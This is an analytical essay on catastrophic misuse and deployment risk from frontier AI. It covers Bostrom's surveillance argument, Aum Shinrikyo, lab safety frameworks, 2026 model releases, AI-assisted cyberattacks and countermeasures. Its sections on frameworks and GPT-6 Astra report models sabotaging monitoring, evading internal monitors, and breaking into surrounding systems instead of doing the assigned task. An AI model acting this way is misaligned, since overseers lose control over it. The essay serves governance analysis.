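Bostrom argues that once a means of mass destruction is easy to use and widely available, states would have to be able to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and refers suspicious behaviour to officers, who can send the police or a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

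Domestic surveillance does little about incentives that push states towards destruction. Bostrom thinks countering those incentives would require global governance strong enough to enforce a ban on the dangerous act. Some technologies would require both surveillance and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom adds that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so he considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby.

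Bostrom does not conclude that anybody should do this. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, points out that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a sufficiently destructive technology appeared. Bostrom also acknowledges that despots could use mass surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that if the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow an alternative.

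Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Heavier policing might gradually turn into totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and so seem to justify even heavier policing. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is fictional and he doesn't estimate how many people repression would radicalise. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens this objection. If halving the apocalyptic residual changes the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should not change the risk by much more.

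A more serious problem is that the people who controlled such a system could use it to seize power or to keep it forever. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether policies of this kind safeguard humanity or globalise power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought power centralisation almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, so it is far from clear that concentrating power to reduce the danger from weapons would make people safer.

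Some proposals are more modest. Ćirković would map possible technologies in advance so that researchers could avoid lines of work that lead towards a black ball. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers and checks its customers is similar to those DNA suppliers, while publishing the weights is more like selling everyone a machine.

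### How many people are both willing and able

These arguments about mass destruction depend on some people being willing to carry it out. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) criticizes scholars for studying dangerous technologies much more than the people who might use them. It compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, almost every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. Despite its more limited access, the second world would be more dangerous if a few of its people wanted to use the weapon and nobody in the first world wanted to use theirs.

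Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He mentions hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives. He has no count to support the figure, and no good count seems to exist. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) collects historical examples of omnicidal agents, people who would kill everyone if they could. The examples show that such people exist, but not how common they are. Torres also recommends asking, as the researcher Luke Kemp does, who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The answer could easily be an organisation that never wanted a catastrophe.

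Even if Bostrom's figure is right, very few of these people may be able to act. Suppose an attack requires training that only 30,000 people in the world have, and one in a million of them is willing to carry it out. The expected number of people both willing and able is then 0.03, so there is probably no such person. If software gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. The totals of 30,000 and 100 million are invented, but they illustrate how spreading the ability could produce many more attackers even if people were no more willing to attack.

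This calculation assumes that skill and willingness are unrelated. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says that people who tried to bring about the end of the world have often been mentally ill and not especially competent, which would further reduce the number of capable attackers. He worries that highly advanced AI could greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". Advice from a capable system would most help people who want to destroy but lack the skill.

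### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that began as a yoga studio in the 1980s, is the best-documented case of what such people can do without AI. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided to hasten it. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. The study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2011) draws on interviews with important members of the group, some of them on death row.

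Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that research to explain why the biological programme failed. In 1990 the group tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison, and may have brewed as much as 450 tonnes of liquid. Mice that received it stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank nearly drowned but did not become ill. The group still sprayed the liquid from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and apparently nobody noticed. From 1992 it worked on anthrax, but it had a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets may have died.

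Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the bacteria, spread them effectively and avoid infecting its own members. The group was also careless and easily distracted, so another group with the same resources might do better.

Aum's sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed 20 people and sickened thousands, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by CNAS, the think tank that published the study. Nielsen calls the group's chemical and biological work "especially successful", but that description fits only the chemical work, and even those results fell far short of an apocalypse. Aum is therefore good evidence that a wealthy group can want mass death and keep trying for years, but also that intent alone is not enough to cause it.

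### Which obstacles AI would remove

AI would probably have helped Aum most by supplying knowledge its members lacked. Their chief biologist had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. A competent adviser could have told him that his material was harmless. Asahara might not have listened, since the group went ahead with spraying even after the mice survived.

Practical skill is harder to supply. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, says a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". An AI assistant that answers questions at every step might replace some of that experience, and researchers have begun to measure how much such assistants help novices.

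Someone with an AI's advice would still have to obtain a dangerous organism. Aum chose not to order one from a culture collection, apparently because it feared that the police could trace the purchase through the supplier's records. Better advice would not have removed that obstacle. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own argument is that people will control the equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and also use AI for defence. He doubts that institutions can adapt quickly enough, but he is considering systems that outperform people at almost every mental task and can act in the physical world. His doubt is less convincing for a system that only gives advice. Cyberattacks need few physical materials, so AI could remove more of the obstacles to them.

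AI could also reduce the number of accomplices an attacker needs. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes, and other members staffed its weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. Anyone who helps with a plot may refuse, leave or go to the police. Aum murdered a disillusioned member who tried to leave. An attacker who could hand most of the work to software would have fewer people to recruit and keep quiet.

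The police had several chances to stop Aum. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the group dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack in 1995. Because Aum was incompetent, its attempts failed for about five years, which gave the police time to notice what it was doing. An attacker with good AI advice might fail less often, which would leave the police less time to catch him.

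## Deploying a system despite known danger

An attacker can get help from a frontier model only if a company has built one and made it available. The people who decide to release a model often know a good deal about what could go wrong, because their staff have tested for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, gives the chief executive or a delegate the authority to make all final decisions about release and to accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members and can act without it. The board can reverse release decisions.

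At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the two approve a report on the risks of the company's models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

The people who decide whether OpenAI deploys a model see mostly summaries of the evidence. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. A separate Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later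 find ways to make it do more. The chief executive therefore decides knowing that the model may be more dangerous than the tests showed.

### What a company loses by waiting

While a company holds back a finished model, its rivals can win customers and staff. Managers who think their company is more careful than others have another reason to release the model. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be true, but any company can make the same argument about its rivals to justify almost any release.

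Delay may sometimes cost a company less than its managers fear. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to its next model, and the company's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and the delay was short. Anthropic put off pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

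Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He also objects that a company trying to lead the industry on safety by staying at the frontier encourages its rivals to race on capability too.

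### Use inside the company

A company can start relying on a model long before selling it. Its engineers may use the model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. In its policy, Anthropic identifies this internal use as the most likely near-term setting for dangerous sabotage by a misaligned system. A model used throughout an AI company could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with evidence about their safety.

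The rules for internal use are looser than those for release. For a model that could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI requires tighter security against theft, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. It is stricter about models with dangerous hacking abilities, which must have safeguards against their own misbehaviour before staff use them on a large scale. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than earlier ones, but it allows itself 30 days from that determination, so the model may have been in use for weeks by the time the analysis is published.

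### Threshold, safeguard, sign-off

A safety framework is meant to settle part of the decision to deploy before the company has a finished product to sell. In it, the company names a dangerous ability, the protection it will require if a model has that ability, and who must confirm that the protection is good enough.

OpenAI sets two risk thresholds for its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Both concern "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

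OpenAI's framework leaves much open in the example of the chief executive whose new model sabotages its monitoring software in one trial out of fifty. OpenAI lists sabotaging safeguards as a topic for research, not as one of its three areas, and its planned response applies only if the model is also High or Critical in one of those areas. If it is, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient despite the sabotage. If it isn't, the framework sets no specific requirement. Either way, the chief executive, who wants to launch before her rival does, makes the final decision.

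In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined more systematically what the framework's wording allows, encourages, requests or demands of the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's safety committee. They concluded that it demands nothing, requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

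The first two parts of that conclusion are weaker than they sound. Coggins and colleagues argue partly that the framework is only a PDF file and so cannot compel anyone, but that is true of any voluntary policy. In the passage they cite on "Medium" capabilities, OpenAI explains only that it dropped the label because the label had played no part in its work. Their point about the chief executive is much stronger, because OpenAI states that the advisory group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

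*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, also points out that OpenAI generally does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who want to release the model decide what is sufficient.

### How the frameworks score

OpenAI's framework is nevertheless one of the better ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is accountable. These four areas count equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets in full. A firm promise earns more than a statement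 that the company "may consider" something.

| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

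The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice already in use for each criterion. This score exceeds the median most in governance, where it is 75% compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore make their release decisions much more accountable by adopting practices that other companies already use.

Almost none of the twelve AI companies commits to looking for kinds of risk that it has not already listed, and none says what probability of severe harm it would accept. Their plans for showing that a system will not escape control score especially low, with a median of 6%. Seven companies score zero on internal audit, and none scores above 50% for having a clear policy to stop development if safeguards fall short.

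The scores measure documents, so a careful company that publishes little may score badly, and a company that breaks its promises may score well. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had promised. They also checked whether a company describes a process, but not whether the process is good. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

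### If a rival goes ahead

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level of that risk without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and confirmed that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

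A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking the same request elsewhere may inconvenience honest customers without stopping the attacker. But the clause's conditions could allow a company to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could then stop only 51 and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. If ten companies had the same clause, the least careful one could pull down the standards of the other nine, much as the most optimistic person decides the outcome in the unilateralist's curse.

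The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker may need only one unprotected model, so a second adds little risk, but a misaligned model can cause its own disaster however many others are already running. A company that relaxes its protections against misbehaviour by its own models because a rival has done so therefore adds a new risk.

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Stelling and colleagues report that in its 2025 policy, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause and turned some planned protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did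 not lower any protection already in place.

The present version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
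| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards | To keep to its own published plans, with no promise to delay |

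"Highly capable" here means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research has sped up enough to roughly double the rate of progress. Exceptional hacking ability alone would not qualify a model, so neither promise to delay would apply to it.

If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors are already creating the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

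The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can keep the right to revise a promise and still mislead people who did not expect it to use that right.

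It is harder to say what Google DeepMind would do. In the version of its safety framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company listed safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold, and described stronger security as "recommended". Because these are not firm commitments, it could weaken its protections without invoking an exception.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

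An optimist can say that caution worked. Anthropic gave defenders first access to a model that many customers would have paid for. A flaw that an organisation repaired in May stayed repaired in June, so even a short delay could have had a lasting benefit. The general release included a protection aimed at the danger Anthropic had identified.

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic only postponed the risk. About two months after the restriction, anyone could buy access to a model of the same class, and its safety depended on filters that a determined attacker might get around. Anthropic alone decided how long defenders needed. The size of the danger was also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

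A company can hold back a valuable model, as the optimist says, but this is weak evidence that written commitments work. Anthropic's current framework has no threshold for hacking ability, and none of the listed changes since the February rewrite removed one, so the company seems to have restricted the model voluntarily. Another chief executive could have released it in April without breaking the policy. The benefit of the delay depends mainly on how many serious flaws the selected organisations repaired before June.

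### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test of a written threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal use of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Staff were therefore already using Astra about four weeks before its release.

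On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given to any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. In 56% of trials in another test, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

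The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but the framework's promise to halt development had less effect than a reader might expect. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls. It restarted its largest paused training run four days before it rated Astra Critical. By the time of the rating, it had already chosen safeguards it considered adequate, so it may have kept to the letter of its promise.

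OpenAI set the standard, judged that it had met it and released the model two days after announcing the rating, which left outsiders almost no time to object. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had done serious work to reduce the risk, and it chose to release the model knowing that some risk remained.

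### Telling a binding commitment from a revocable one

To judge a company's rule against releasing a dangerous system, an outsider can first find out who may waive it and whether that person gains from the release. A rule that the chief executive can waive alone is closer to a statement of intent than a binding limit. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. This is somewhat stronger, but it doesn't cover decisions justified in other ways.

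The wording should also let a reader predict what the company will do. Words such as "may", "as appropriate" and "sufficient" usually mean that the company will decide later. A promise not to release a model if testers can bypass its safeguards in more than 1% of attempts would be easy to check. Stelling and colleagues found no company with such a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse.

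Old versions of a framework are worth comparing with new ones, especially around a release. xAI published specific thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Anthropic helpfully publishes a record of its changes, but it can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect. A binding rule would require enough notice of changes for people to object, or would prevent changes from applying to models already in development.

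Outside checks matter more if the company cannot choose when they happen. Anthropic guarantees a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, although the Trust can request a review at other times. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Penalties also make a company's rules more binding, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework.

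When a company announces a pause, outsiders should ask what has stopped. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described Anthropic's November decision as a delay to pre-training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause on general release. The difference matters because delaying training postpones the model's creation, whereas a company that pauses only release may still let its own staff use a finished model.

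A commitment is hardest to keep when a careless rival moves first. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while acknowledging in its new policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

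## Misuse by outsiders

A company that releases a model gives up much of its control over how people use it. Some users will be criminals, and some will work for hostile governments. Incident records already include many cases of AI-assisted fraud, and in autumn 2026 attackers began using AI agents far more often to break into computer networks.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Many of these attackers use an "agentic offensive framework", software that connects an AI model to hacking tools. An operator sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next step, often against many targets at once. ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July, has received the most attention. It is intended for penetration testing, in which experts break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to The Hacker News'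 *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted it within weeks. In the campaigns known so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks, so these are cases of misuse, not loss of control.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* says AI is making attacks faster and cheaper, largely because anyone can get the frameworks used in them and run them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own computers. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency had not found attackers exploiting any new kinds of weakness. It thought ordinary good security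 practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also produce a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can spot them fairly easily for now. But an AI agent may take only minutes to find a forgotten access key that nobody would have noticed for years.

Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts did not yet see a rise in attacks to match the surge in flaws that software companies were discovering. Both reports can be true if attackers were mostly using agents against old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

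American agencies describe a similar pattern but give few numbers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. An executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the title does not imply that the attackers have a superhuman system. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate failed attempts from successful break-ins.

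Two companies have given a better idea of scale. Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state, tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike described a campaign in which another China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. That is fewer than one target in twenty, but a low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker when an agent reduces the effort each attempt takes.

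Japan has published the most useful counts, because its companies must report data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access each month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold between September and early October.

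Nobody has established how many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, although Nippon.com says people think many did. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from dozens of its customers, so reports may rise faster than attacks. On the other hand, the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. The Japanese counts are good evidence of a sharp rise in breaches, and the British and American statements are good evidence that attackers are using AI, but neither shows how much of the rise AI caused.

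### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It may be the largest financial theft ever, but it is about a sixteenth of the $100 billion loss that Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies this.

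Constantin (2026) summarises Binance's own account of the hack in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's wallets searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a version that contained malware. Binance noticed, gave him a new computer and changed his login details, but by then the attackers knew what he did and who his colleagues were. In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer received a coding test that contained malware.

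On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November, Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

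People disagree about how much AI helped the thieves. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed and the way the thieves spread the money across thousands of wallets suggest that they used AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool, and that none of the other steps "required a model".

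Segal's view fits the public evidence best. An ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes and move money through thousands of accounts, so speed is a weak sign of AI. Gaining access took almost five months and depended on deceiving two engineers. The thieves may have used AI to write convincing messages or better malware, but nobody has shown that they did. Zhao's remark is weak evidence, because a founder has an obvious reason to blame a new technology for his company's security failure.

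The theft does show that an attacker can use a company's own AI tools against it. In its December warning, the FBI advised organisations to require a person's approval before any internal AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, can start a payment or change a record. The FBI was giving general advice, not diagnosing what went wrong at Binance.

### Novices in the laboratory

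Biological attacks could kill far more people than cyberattacks, but the best evidence on how AI affects this risk comes from experiments with volunteers. Researchers measure "uplift", or how much better people perform with an AI model than without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial so far of novices doing complex biological work in a real laboratory. Participants worked either with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Access to the models did not increase the share of novices who completed the work in the time available. Those with access did seem more likely to start a task and to get further through it, but this finding comes from exploratory analyses, which are better at suggesting ideas than at confirming them.

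Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that practical laboratory skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Danzig said much the same of Aum Shinrikyo, noting that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel.

Experiments on a computer can measure whether a model helps novices find and use information, but not whether they could then do the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial warn that strong results on tests of knowledge may overstate how much models help with physical work.

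The laboratory trial is reassuring only about novices using models from around mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may already be out of date. The trial is also weak evidence about people with some training. Someone like Aum's chief biologist, a virologist working with bacteria, might gain more from a model than a novice would, because he already has the manual skills and lacks only particular facts. A trial with trained biologists working outside their specialty would measure that danger better.

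### Restricting access

The simplest precaution is to let fewer people use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Such limits keep the newest abilities away from attackers who will not go to much trouble to get them, and they give defenders time. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft expects powerful capabilities to spread beyond the leading models sooner or later. It wants governments and companies to use the time before then to strengthen the systems that attackers could target with those capabilities.

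The burden falls mainly on honest people who are not on the list. A small hospital's IT staff, for instance, may wait months for a tool that a large bank already has, even though both face the same attackers. The developer also loses sales.

A determined actor can use a slightly weaker model, buy access from an illegal reseller or break into the account of someone who has permission. The NCSC mentions the first two as causes of the autumn's attacks. Those attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, which does not require the most capable model, so tighter limits on the newest models would probably have prevented few of them. Restricting access is more useful when a model can do something that no widely available model can.

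### Checking who the customer is

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are and where their money comes from, under "Know Your Customer" rules. Microsoft wants governments to expand similar checks for AI, in proportion to the risk. Companies would check customers who want enough computing power to train a frontier model, or special access to high-risk capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs that the customer has been hacked or is evading the rules. Most people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe, would not have to prove anything.

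Identity checks deter people who fear being caught, and they give the police a lead after an attack. Aum apparently feared being traced through a supplier's records, which suggests that the risk of being caught can matter even to a group set on mass murder.

The checks are hardest on honest customers who have trouble proving who they are, such as a new company with no trading history or a dissident who wants to keep her work secret from a government. They also cost money, which Microsoft can afford more easily than a small competitor can. This is a reason to examine the details of Microsoft's proposal closely, but not to reject the idea.

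A determined actor will look for the supplier with the weakest checks, so Microsoft wants countries to agree on a common minimum standard for these checks, including when to examine a customer more closely. Even then, some attackers would get through. The thieves who robbed Binance invented a company and put its "chief executive" on a video call to fool one engineer. People willing to do that could probably invent a convincing customer. Suppliers can make this harder by asking who ultimately controls the customer, but a state can provide a real company with real directors and genuine papers.

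### Monitoring accounts

A developer can also monitor what customers do after giving them access. This can catch people whom an identity check would miss, such as an honest customer who later turns to crime or a thief using a stolen account. A series of fifty requests may clearly add up to an attack even if each one looks harmless. If the developer notices in time, it can close the account and warn the target.

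Monitoring for misuse is difficult mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its monitoring software catches 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flagged user in a hundred is an attacker. Staff would have to read thousands of private conversations to find the attackers, and closing every flagged account would punish the innocent users too.

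Monitoring works better when the developer has already limited who can use the riskiest abilities. Suppose the same software watched 10,000 approved customers, ten of whom were attackers. It would flag about ten attackers and ten innocent customers, and a small team could investigate all twenty. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why access limits, identity checks and monitoring work better together than separately.

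Security professionals are likely to cause many of the false alarms, because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask a model for the same help. The only difference may be whether the target's owner has agreed, which the developer often cannot see. A determined actor can exploit this by posing as a legitimate professional, or can switch to a supplier that monitors use less closely. Running an open-weight model on private computers avoids monitoring most completely, because no company sees the requests.

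Most of these precautions are still largely up to the developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents. But the voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for extensive measures to prevent misuse.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Access limits, identity checks and monitoring work only if the developer hosts the model. A developer that intends to publish the weights has to build protection into the model, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

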